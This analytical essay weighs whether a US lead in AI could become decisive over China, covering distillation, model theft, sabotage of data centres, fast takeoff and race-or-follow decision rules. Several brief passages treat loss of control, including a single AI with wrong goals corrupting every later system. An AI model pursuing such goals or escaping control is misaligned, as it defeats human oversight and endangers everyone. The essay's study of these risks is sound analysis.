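The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how it compares with American models depends heavily on the test. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest American models at hacking. In a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it averaged 32 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent, according to The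 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the copied outputs would contain few examples of that skill. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards and so saw abilities that a copier could not easily reach. If this explanation is right, a leader can sell its AI worldwide and still keep its most dangerous skills largely to itself.

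### How followers keep up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not benefit from following American ones. Chinese companies can distill American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same training material more cheaply, and read published research. They can also smuggle American chips or steal secrets.

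Sometimes just knowing that something works helps rivals catch up. OpenAI released its first "thinking" model in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published much of its method.

Even the leader's security work can help a follower. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

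A government seeking dominance would probably close as many of these channels as it could. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months is therefore a better guide to its lead than the about six months that analysts measure while American companies sell their models to the public. Closing the channels would roughly double the lead, assuming the leader's own progress didn't speed up.

Theft could erase a lead faster than any other kind of copying. The Soviet Union stole the American plutonium bomb design, which historians think saved it a year or two, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors before its first test in 1949. A finished AI model is a file, so a thief could start using it almost at once. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to use it better. In that case, he suggests, China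 would make espionage a priority.

A state that stole the leader's AGI would still need chips to run it. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had the same AGI, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies. The stolen model would also become outdated as the leader built better ones, unless the thief could keep stealing them.

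So far that huge advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about six months, which suggests that following is very effective. The advantage could matter more if following became harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed its releases as a result. American companies have also improved their defences against distillation. The article estimates that the gap could grow to nine months.

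The leader might also slow down for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before China overtakes them. ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the lead by less than this suggests. If American companies spent six extra months testing each model before release, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer for a new model to learn from, and the lead might hardly change.

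Limits on computing power would hurt the leader more than its rivals. But each step up in AI ability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so giving up a large share of it slows progress less than one might expect. If the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, it could halve its supply three times and still have twice as much. The biggest American projects may have a smaller advantage, because several companies share the total and use much of it to serve customers.

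### Copying weapons is harder than copying AI

A follower that matched the leader's AI might still lack the weapons the leader had built with it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a state can fail to copy one even with stolen plans. Germany had its own version of HMS Dreadnought in service within three years, because a country with good shipyards and steelworks already had most of the skills required. The American F-22 stealth fighter was much harder to copy. Chinese hackers had stolen data on American stealth aircraft, but China's closest equivalent, the J-20, still entered service about 12 years after the F-22, and the first J-20s flew with Russian engines.

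The main difficulty, on this account, is that plans leave out much of what engineers know. Thousands of parts have to work together under extreme conditions, and teams learn to make them do so through years of testing and failure. Much of that knowledge exists only in the habits of those teams.

The difficulty of copying complex weapons, even from stolen plans, is good evidence against the claim that espionage makes every lead short. But that complexity also slows the state that develops the weapon first. The United States chose the F-22's design in 1991 and did not declare the aircraft ready for combat until 2005. A state with a one-year lead would need AGI to make that process many times faster, and a rival that acquired the same AGI might use it to work out what the plans left out.

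A rival may also be able to counter the leader's forces without copying them. Ukraine stopped most of Russia's jet-powered drones with cheap interceptors, and a nuclear power needs only to make sure that enough of its missiles survive. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore matters much less for a rival trying to counter the leader's forces than for one trying to match them.

### Sabotage as deterrence

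Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would stop a leader before its lead became decisive. They would have reason to disable its AI project because everyone would be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI, and rivals would face domination if it kept control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. If every state expects a bid for dominance to end in sabotage, none should attempt one.

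*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly drastic actions a rival could take. The rival would begin by spying on the project, for which a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, might be enough. It could then secretly corrupt the training data, extort employees or make the chips fail more often. Next, it could openly hack the systems that cool and power the data centres. It could then launch missile strikes on the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

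Defending against all this would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. A buried one would take three to five times as long to build, and the project would cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

They think this standoff already exists, but it depends on rivals being able to recognise a bid for dominance. The same data centre can run a chatbot one week and train a military AI the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspectors could not tell civilian from military AI without seeing code and data that no government would want to reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, though they call the idea speculative.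 Vaynman and Volpe still expect outsiders to learn of major breakthroughs fairly quickly, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their successes.

Even a rival that could see everything the leader was doing would have to decide when to act. Companies already use each generation of AI to help build the next, so an intelligence explosion would have no obvious starting point. A rival that attacked early would risk a war over a danger that might never appear, but if it waited for proof, the leader might already have copied the finished model to other sites.

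To close the gap in computing power by destroying data centres, China would have to disable about 94 per cent of American computing power, given the ratio of 16 to 1. It could interrupt a single training project by disabling much less, but the United States could restart the project elsewhere.

Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault does not learn that its rival is willing to act, so it is likely to try training the AI again. Mistaking an ordinary fault for sabotage is more dangerous, because the government might then retaliate against a state that has done nothing.

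States have been reluctant to attack the nuclear programmes of powerful rivals. The United States seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and together with the United States it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have nuclear weapons. This record suggests that spying and deniable sabotage of an American or Chinese AGI project are much more likely than missile strikes.

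Sabotage seems more likely to delay a leading state than to stop it. Iran replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet and went on to enrich far more uranium. A delay could still help a rival that needed a few more months to catch up or protect its nuclear forces.

### When beliefs are enough

Mueller's chapter is about preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival to stop it from becoming more dangerous later. He argues that the actual pace of AI progress matters less for peace than what leaders believe about it. A government that expects a rival to gain an advantage could start a war to prevent it, even if the rival would never have gained one.

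Suppose a government thinks its rival's AI project has a 30 per cent chance of leading to domination, which it counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by 15, while retaliation would add a loss of 5, so sabotage looks worthwhile. If the government put the chance at 5 per cent, sabotage would reduce the expected loss by only 2.5, and the government would hold back. Either decision depends on the government's estimate, even if the true chance is zero.

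AI companies make this problem worse because dramatic predictions help them attract investment. When a government tells its own citizens that whoever wins AI wins everything, its rivals hear it too. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its power, but he admits that the American government has much less influence over such beliefs than the companies do.

The leader can misjudge the situation too. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many Americans see China as catching up regardless of test results, partly because they mistake its ambitions for achievements. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack a rival to preserve its advantage. A state that never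 felt far enough ahead would be more likely to do so.

The usual ways of deterring an attack work less well against sabotage of an AI programme. A state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own programme to destroy the leader's, so a threat of equal sabotage would not deter it. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might doubt that the leader would carry out that threat over a few damaged servers.

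Mueller does not think such a war is likely. Major wars are usually easiest to deter because their costs are obvious, and leaders seldom take large risks knowingly. He worries more about small or secret attacks that escalate. He also sees a warning in Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, when its leaders felt that waiting would be worse. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AGI race decisively might reason the same way.

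The leader can make waiting look less frightening to rivals, for example by sharing some of its technology or letting them see more of its work. But this also helps rivals catch up or attack more effectively. Rivals might also distrust these measures, since the leader could withdraw them later. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

### Allies and suppliers

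States that cannot match the leader alone can combine against it, which political scientists call balancing. How quickly they combine depends on how clearly they see the threat. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and within three weeks Britain and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement to fight Germany together, despite two decades of mutual distrust. But France and Russia took until 1894 to form an alliance against the German Empire, which had become the strongest state on the continent in 1871. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no alliance formed to balance the United States, even though its military power was far greater than any other state's.

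A lead in AI might look more like the slow cases, because it involves no border crossing that anyone could photograph. A leader that offered cheap AI to its friends could also give many states a reason to stay out of a coalition. The response would also depend on which state led. If China led, the United States and its allies would control most of the world's advanced chipmaking. If the United States led, a coalition of China and Russia would have to do without most of those chipmakers.

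Suppliers can put pressure on a leader without a formal alliance. After China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets in April 2025, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory for a week in May. By July, Washington had lifted some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software, as part of a truce. Withholding chips or chipmaking machines would take longer to hurt, because the leader could keep running its existing data centres and would mainly be prevented from adding more.

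Rivals can restore their nuclear deterrents within months by hiding and dispersing the forces they have, but building new weapons takes much longer. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024.

The times in this table are rough and assume that the rival has recognised the danger and begun to act.

| Response | Time before it has an effect | Main weakness |
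|---|---|---|
| Steal a finished AI model | Days to months, once spies have access | The thief has fewer chips, and the model soon falls behind |
| Copy released models and published methods | About 6 months | The leader can stop releasing them |
| Catch up without following the leader | More than a year | Chips are scarce |
| Sabotage AI projects | Weeks to months | It delays more than it prevents, and may start a war |
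| Withhold critical materials | A few months | The leader can stockpile or find substitutes |
| Withhold chips and chipmaking machines | A year or more | Existing data centres keep running |
| Form an alliance | Weeks in open war, otherwise years | States may prefer to befriend the leader |
| Hide and disperse nuclear forces | Months | Accidents become more likely |
| Build more nuclear weapons | Several years | The leader can see them coming |
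| Copy a complex weapon | A decade or more | Stolen plans leave out practical knowledge |

The quick responses can give a rival time to carry out the slower ones. A rival might steal a model to narrow the gap and sabotage the leader's next project while moving its own missiles out of sight. China could do all of these things, and Russia could do some of them. Brazil or Indonesia, with neither nuclear weapons nor a leading AI industry, would depend mostly on friendly states and on whatever exports it could withhold.

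## Which of these arguments would a fast takeoff overturn?

Most of a rival's responses take months or years, so their value depends on how much the leader can achieve in the meantime. If a rival reaches each capability L years after the leader, and research runs s times faster than normal, the leader is ahead by roughly L × s years of normal progress.

| Lead | Research twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
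|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
| 14 months | 2.3 years | 11.7 years | 58 years |

American AI is roughly six months ahead of Chinese AI, and ChinaTalk expects the gap would be about 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. If progress ran at 50 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth 25 years, close to the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the coalition and Iraq in 1991. At 10 times the normal speed, it would be worth only five years. The United States could not dictate terms to Beijing even though it had a stealth fighter in service about 12 years before China did.

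Self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no runaway growth, would bring many of the same dangers.

However, the gap would take time to open. Suppose the leader's research suddenly becomes ten times as fast, and its rival's does the same six months later. The leader is ahead by half a year of ordinary progress on the first day, and by five years only after six months. The calculation also assumes that the lead stays the same length in months. If the rival's delay is mostly research, such as working out how the leader trained its model, the rival's own AI could shorten it. At ten times the normal research speed, a rival that cut its delay from six months to one would be only ten months of ordinary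 progress behind.

Most importantly, the calculation covers ideas, not equipment. In the earlier hypothetical weapons programme, much faster design and somewhat faster testing only halved the total time, so a six-month lead amounted to about one year of progress on finished weapons at the original pace. When testing and production also sped up greatly, the programme ran nearly nine times as fast, and the same lead amounted to more than four years. Hacking tools don't have to be manufactured, so a leader could use its whole advantage in cyberattacks almost at once.

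### A verdict on each argument

How well the sceptical arguments hold up depends on how far the speed-up spreads. A slow takeoff leaves time for everything else to change too. In a fast takeoff confined to software, AI research speeds up tens of times within months, but factories, power stations and armies change at roughly their present pace. In a fast takeoff that reaches industry, robots and factories also multiply, and physical output doubles every few months. The verdicts in the table are judgements that assume the leader is six months to a year ahead.

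| Sceptical argument | What it assumes about time | Slow takeoff | Fast, software only | Fast, robots and factories too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual, so no single step is decisive | A rival stays only a step or two behind | Holds | Weaker | Weaker |
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Reorganising takes years | Holds | Mostly holds | Weaker |
| Factories, energy and experiments limit the pace | Building and testing take years | Holds | Holds | Mostly fails |
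| One economy cannot outgrow all the others | Output takes a year or more to double | Holds | Holds | Weaker, and fails if output doubles monthly |
| Rivals copy or steal the technology | They catch up before the leader can use its lead | Holds | Weaker | Weaker |
| Rivals sabotage the leader's AI | They notice in time and act within months | Holds | Unclear | Unclear |
| Suppliers and allies restrain the leader | Shortages hurt within months | Holds | Weaker | Weaker |
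| Armies find counters to new weapons | Counters arrive within weeks or months | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails |
| Conquered people resist | Occupation costs lives for years | Holds | Holds | Weaker |
| Victims of cyberattack recover | Repairs are quicker than new attacks | Holds | Weaker | Weaker |
| Nuclear powers hide and disperse their forces | They have months of warning | Holds | Mostly holds | Unclear |
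| Nuclear powers build more missiles | Defences take at least as long to build | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Nobody can test a disarming strike | Nothing | Holds | Holds | Weaker |
| No AI can predict chance events or supply missing information | Nothing | Holds | Holds | Holds, but protects less |
| The leader may lose control of its AI | Safety work takes time | Holds | Stronger | Stronger |

Every argument holds in a slow takeoff, because a rival has time to copy, adapt or rebuild. The leader might still do very well, for instance by adopting AI faster than a rival with more rigid institutions, as Prussia did with railways and rifles.

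Several arguments survive a software-only takeoff because that scenario assumes physical production stays slow. The leader could design better submarine sensors and interceptors, but it would still have to build them, and its rival could keep adding missiles in the meantime. Most armed forces would also keep fighting with the equipment they had. New software could improve drones already in service, perhaps faster than an opposing army could counter each update, but the leader could not quickly multiply its forces. It would have to win mainly by using computers to hack, analyse data it already had, and influence people.

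A fast takeoff would make it harder for rivals to keep up in software. Ord defines generation time as the time one AI system takes to produce a better one. A rival six months behind is one generation behind if the generation time is six months, but six generations behind if it falls to one month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AI at stage 30 could dominate a rival at stage 29. Their doubt is less reassuring when the gap is six stages, though nobody knows whether six would be enough to dominate.

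A fast takeoff would also make theft less useful to rivals. If the leader's research ran at ten times the normal speed, a model stolen three months ago would be 2.5 years out of date, measured in ordinary progress. Theft would still help somewhat, because the thief could use the stolen model in its own research.

Chip suppliers would lose much of their leverage over a leader whose software kept improving on the chips it already had. They could still limit how many copies of its AI it ran, and foreign magnet suppliers could still slow its drone production. The effect on sabotage is harder to judge. A takeoff lasting months would give a rival little time to notice it and choose a target, but if research ran ten times faster, the leader would lose ten months of ordinary progress in a one-month interruption. The rival would gain only if its own research kept going.

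A software-only takeoff favours the leader most in cyberattack, because the leader could find new ways into a network about as fast as a victim could repair the damage. The leader would still have trouble keeping its advantage secret after using it.

If robots and factories sped up as well, conventional war would become much easier for the leader. Suppose both sides start with equal stocks of weapons, which grow in step with output that doubles every three months. A leader six months ahead would have four times as many weapons as its rival and, under the Lanchester square law, 16 times the strength. If each of its weapons were also three times as good, it would have 48 times the strength, close to the advantage needed to repeat the 1991 victory over Iraq. With enough robots, the leader would also lose fewer lives in an occupation.

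The same industrial growth would make missile defence more affordable. In the earlier example, a leader with an economy the size of its rival's had to spend half its output to stop the rival's missiles. With four times the rival's output, it would have to spend about 12.5 per cent. The rival could no longer rely on building missiles faster than the leader could build defences. It could still hide weapons, and it would probably see thousands of new satellites or underwater sensors being deployed. It is unclear whether hiding would still work, because that depends on whether the rival reacted to the first signs or waited.

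A six-month lead would let one economy outgrow all the others only if its output doubled about once a month. Even doubling every few months would be much faster than Binder's estimate of one to two years. The scenario that most weakens the sceptics' case therefore needs a second acceleration, in industry, which could come years after the one in software.

A fast takeoff would strengthen one sceptical argument, that the leader may lose control of its AI. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates dangers more than safety research and other work that reduces them. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones, and a single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt every later system. The leader would reach these dangers first, so its lead could leave less time for anyone to warn it.

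### What no intelligence could do

A fast takeoff would not overturn some sceptical arguments, because they concern things that no AI could do however fast it improved. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, offers these arguments as a way to stop debates about AGI from becoming "Calvinball", a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go.

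Fearon illustrates the problem with an imaginary argument about nuclear deterrence. One person suggests that AGI could hack a rival's nuclear command system, and the other replies that the rival can disconnect it from outside networks. The first then suggests that AGI could build a perfect missile shield, and the other replies that the rival could smuggle its weapons in. When the first person claims that AGI would detect all the smuggling, Fearon can only answer, "That would really be something."

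Fearon argues that if people may assume any such ability, the only rational course would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Aschenbrenner and others who expect dominance do not claim quite this much, but they sometimes turn to another imagined weapon when a sceptic finds an answer to the first.

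Sceptics can break the same rule by assuming that a countermeasure will be ready when the rival needs it. Thoroughly isolating a command network, or hiding weapons in a foreign country, could take months or years. Many of Fearon's answers to imagined threats therefore depend on how much time the rival has. It would be fairer to settle in advance how many months the leader has, what it can build in that time, and how much the rival can see.

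Fearon also cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND paper in which Edward Geist and Alvin Moon discuss limits that come from the laws of physics and from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Such limits exist, since greater intelligence would not let a spacecraft travel faster than light. But few of the firm limits apply to the abilities a leading state would want, such as finding submarines, which physics does not forbid.

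Complexity theory would limit a leader less than it seems to. An online essay, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that the theory's results mainly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem exactly. A leader would need a good answer to only one case. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of points is hard in general, but in 2006 mathematicians found the exact answer for a set of 85,900 points.

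Sceptics can reasonably reply that nobody had arranged those points to avoid detection. A government hiding its missiles can add decoys until its own case is one of the hard ones. Geist's argument about sensor fusion works this way, and it is stronger than a general appeal to complexity theory. It still depends on the rival making enough convincing decoys before the leader learns to recognise them.

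Randomness also gives only limited protection. No AI could predict a private coin toss, and Fearon notes that the protection lasts at least until the order goes out, but afterwards the leader can watch what happens. The missile launcher in the earlier example could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres half an hour after its last sighting. If the leader saw it one minute before impact and could still steer the warhead, the area would shrink to about 1.4 square kilometres. Continuous observation would make prediction unnecessary. The leader would need enough satellites and a way to send updates to a warhead in flight, and its rival could try to jam those updates.

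Predicting people is a harder case. Fearon compares forecasting a war several years ahead with forecasting whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next year. Weather forecasters cannot do that, but they know that July is usually wetter than January. Similarly, an AI might be unable to predict which day a general will attack and still be good at judging which threats would make a government back down. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a LessWrong essay, argues that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until prediction fails. Whether the whole brain does so is an open question, and people reliably do some very improbable things, such as travelling to the moon.

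Missing information limits any intelligence, but a leader can gather more information by building sensors. If it puts many more sensors in the oceans, for example, it may later detect traces of submarines that no existing sensor has found. This argument therefore holds almost completely in a software-only takeoff and weakens as industry speeds up.

The argument that a disarming strike cannot be tested looks the least likely of these to be overturned. In the earlier example of a rival with 112 nuclear targets, the leader could tolerate a failure rate of only about 0.09 per cent for each target. To be 95 per cent confident of that from trials alone, it would need about 3,300 successes in a row, and it cannot run those trials on a rival's submarines.

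But the leader could test parts of the plan in peacetime. A system that located all 112 targets every day would make 3,360 predictions in a month. The leader could check some of them against later photographs or against submarines returning to port, and it could rehearse cyberattacks on copies of the rival's networks. These tests would not be independent, because a system that can find a submarine on Monday can probably find it again on Tuesday. The leader would also learn nothing from them about how the rival's forces would behave in a real attack. Even so, a president who had seen an AI make thousands of correct predictions might be more willing to believe the next one, so the argument would deter less strongly than it does now.

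Each of these limits leaves some uncertainty that no AI could remove. That uncertainty protects a nuclear power because the leading state would have to risk its own cities to attack. Fearon's arguments are much weaker for a state that could not retaliate, because the leading state could attack it, learn from the failures and try again.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies already use their systems to build better ones, so whether a takeoff will be fast is partly an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main published measures. All of those in the table come from the companies or from workers judging their own productivity.

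| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity | About 4 times | Anthropic staff |
| Code added per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many lines | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
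| Share of research computing power used by AI that writes code for the company | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimate of how much AI raises their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey |

The study's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI. He and his colleagues think the figure of four is very likely too high. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced software developers down, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, and OpenAI's figure shows how much computing power its AI programmers use, not how much they achieve.

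Tests of AI models' research ability give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally do better than people at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours to work on them. The same models often fail at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues use the evidence to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces better algorithms. If any part of the loop is weak, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration dies out.

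They measure the strength of each part as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

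The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has quadrupled since then, each point has added about 9 per cent (1.09^16 is about 4). If it has only doubled, each point has added about 4 per cent. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold.

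The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when one counts every stage of building a model. If that is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate. But OpenAI's figure suggests that research inputs are growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues are confident about the direction of change, because AI adds more to research than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

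Even if the acceleration began, it might be brief. AI may quickly improve the easiest parts of the process and then be slowed by the rest. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments also need computing power, and new data centres need permission and electricity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

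Acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is most likely in tasks where a computer can check the result, such as software development, games and mathematics. Hacking is similar, since attackers usually know at once whether they have broken in, but tracking submarines and commanding armies don't provide such quick feedback. A leader might therefore have an L × s of decades in cyberattack and only a few years in the skills it would need to disarm a nuclear rival.

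Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless warn that an acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power between states. Based on their calculation, that outcome looks possible but not imminent. The philosopher David Thorstad is more doubtful. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that predictions of AI quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rest on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported.

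Forecasters are divided too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about the argument that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument was broadly right at between 41 and 60 per cent, much as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would not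 necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because good ideas could still become harder to find.

Ord gives another, mathematical reason to expect a limit. He shows that however much each new system improves on the last, growth can run away towards infinity only if the time taken to produce each generation shrinks towards zero. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink that far. A new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades to develop, and a better way of training a model takes months. Some of the software around a model can change in seconds, but the gains from improving that software alone would soon run out.

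Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over work from people, continue at a high but steady rate once the time between AI generations could fall no further, and slow as the systems approached some ceiling. The gap between a leader and a follower, measured in ordinary progress, would widen in the first phase, stay roughly constant in the second and shrink in the third. A leader would therefore have to use its advantage before the follower reached the same ceiling. Ord adds that an explosion might stop well short of the limits of intelligence, for lack of data or because of flaws in the AI that started it. Two states might then stop at different levels, and the follower might stop at the higher one.

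Governments would find it hard to tell which phase they were in. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will run away, because that depends on what happens later. Some popular measures are also misleading. METR, for example, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length became infinite, Ord says, it would show only that the AI was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would warn governments earlier that their time to respond was shrinking.

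## When is it rational to follow instead of race?

A government has to decide how hard to push for AGI long before it can tell how fast a takeoff will be. It can race, putting enough money, chips and political priority into AI to reach AGI before anyone else. Or it can follow, staying behind the leader and adopting what the leader has shown to work. Following is cheaper and lets a state learn from others' mistakes, but it leaves the state exposed if AGI turns out to give the leader a decisive advantage.

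### A simple rule

Four numbers capture the core of the choice. The chance that a state with sole possession of AGI could dominate the others is p. Racing lowers the chance that a rival gets AGI alone by an amount q. D is the loss a state suffers if a rival dominates it, and C is the extra cost and risk of racing, including the risk of losing control of an AI built in haste. Racing pays if

p × q × D > C

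Suppose a rival has a 40 per cent chance of getting AGI alone if a state follows and a 10 per cent chance if it races, so q, the reduction from racing, is 0.3. If domination counts as a loss of 100 and racing as a loss of 5, racing is rational when p, the probability that AGI would be decisive, is above 5 ÷ (0.3 × 100), or about 17 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sceptic can be right that AGI would probably not be decisive and still have a reason to race. On these figures, someone who put p at only 25 per cent should race.

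The sceptical arguments change different terms in the rule.

| Sceptical argument | Term it changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers can still retaliate | Lowers p | The leader cannot impose its will on a state it cannot disarm |
| Armies and factories adapt slowly | Lowers p | Rivals may catch up before the leader can use its advantage |
| Rivals copy or steal the leader's AI | Lowers p | Sole possession lasts only months |
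| Rivals can sabotage an AI project | Lowers q, raises C | A racing state may lose its lead or provoke a war |
| A state in a hurry may lose control of its AI | Raises C | Racing leaves less time for safety work |

The rule depends on p, the chance that all five links in the argument for a decisive advantage hold. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, p is 33 per cent and the state should race. At 70 per cent each, p is almost exactly at the 17 per cent threshold, and at 60 per cent each it is 8 per cent, so the state should follow. No analyst can reliably tell whether a link's chance is 60 or 80 per cent, so nobody has the numbers the rule needs.

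Governments will act on some estimate of p even if nobody writes it down. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

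### Gains that fall short of dominance

The rule counts only the danger of domination, but a state might also lose something by coming second to a leader that could not dominate it. If that smaller loss is G, racing pays if

q × (p × D + (1 − p) × G) > C

If G is 10 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for p falls from 17 to about 7 per cent. If G is above about 17, racing is better than following even if AGI could never be decisive.

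The size of G depends partly on whether early gains last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) suggests that AGI might turn an early lead into a lasting one more easily than earlier general-purpose technologies did. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief takes a view closer to Jeffrey Ding's, that spreading AI matters more than building the best model. If the second view is right, a follower that adopts AI quickly loses little by coming second, and G is small.

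Mateusz, a researcher writing on LessWrong, points out that advocates of racing seldom explain what the United States would do with a lead that fell short of dominance. The United States might eventually be able to win a war against China, but only with heavy losses. The two countries could then settle into a standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons than before and proxy wars that might escalate. A state that raced because it believed p was high would have incurred C and ended up less safe.

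### How the rival's choice changes the answer

The simple rule also treats a rival's behaviour as fixed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equally placed countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. When only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of getting there first. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

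(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

This is the simple rule in different symbols. If x is 0.2, c is 5 and the gap between A and B is 100 × p, the threshold for p is again about 17 per cent. Above that threshold, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would do better if neither accelerated.

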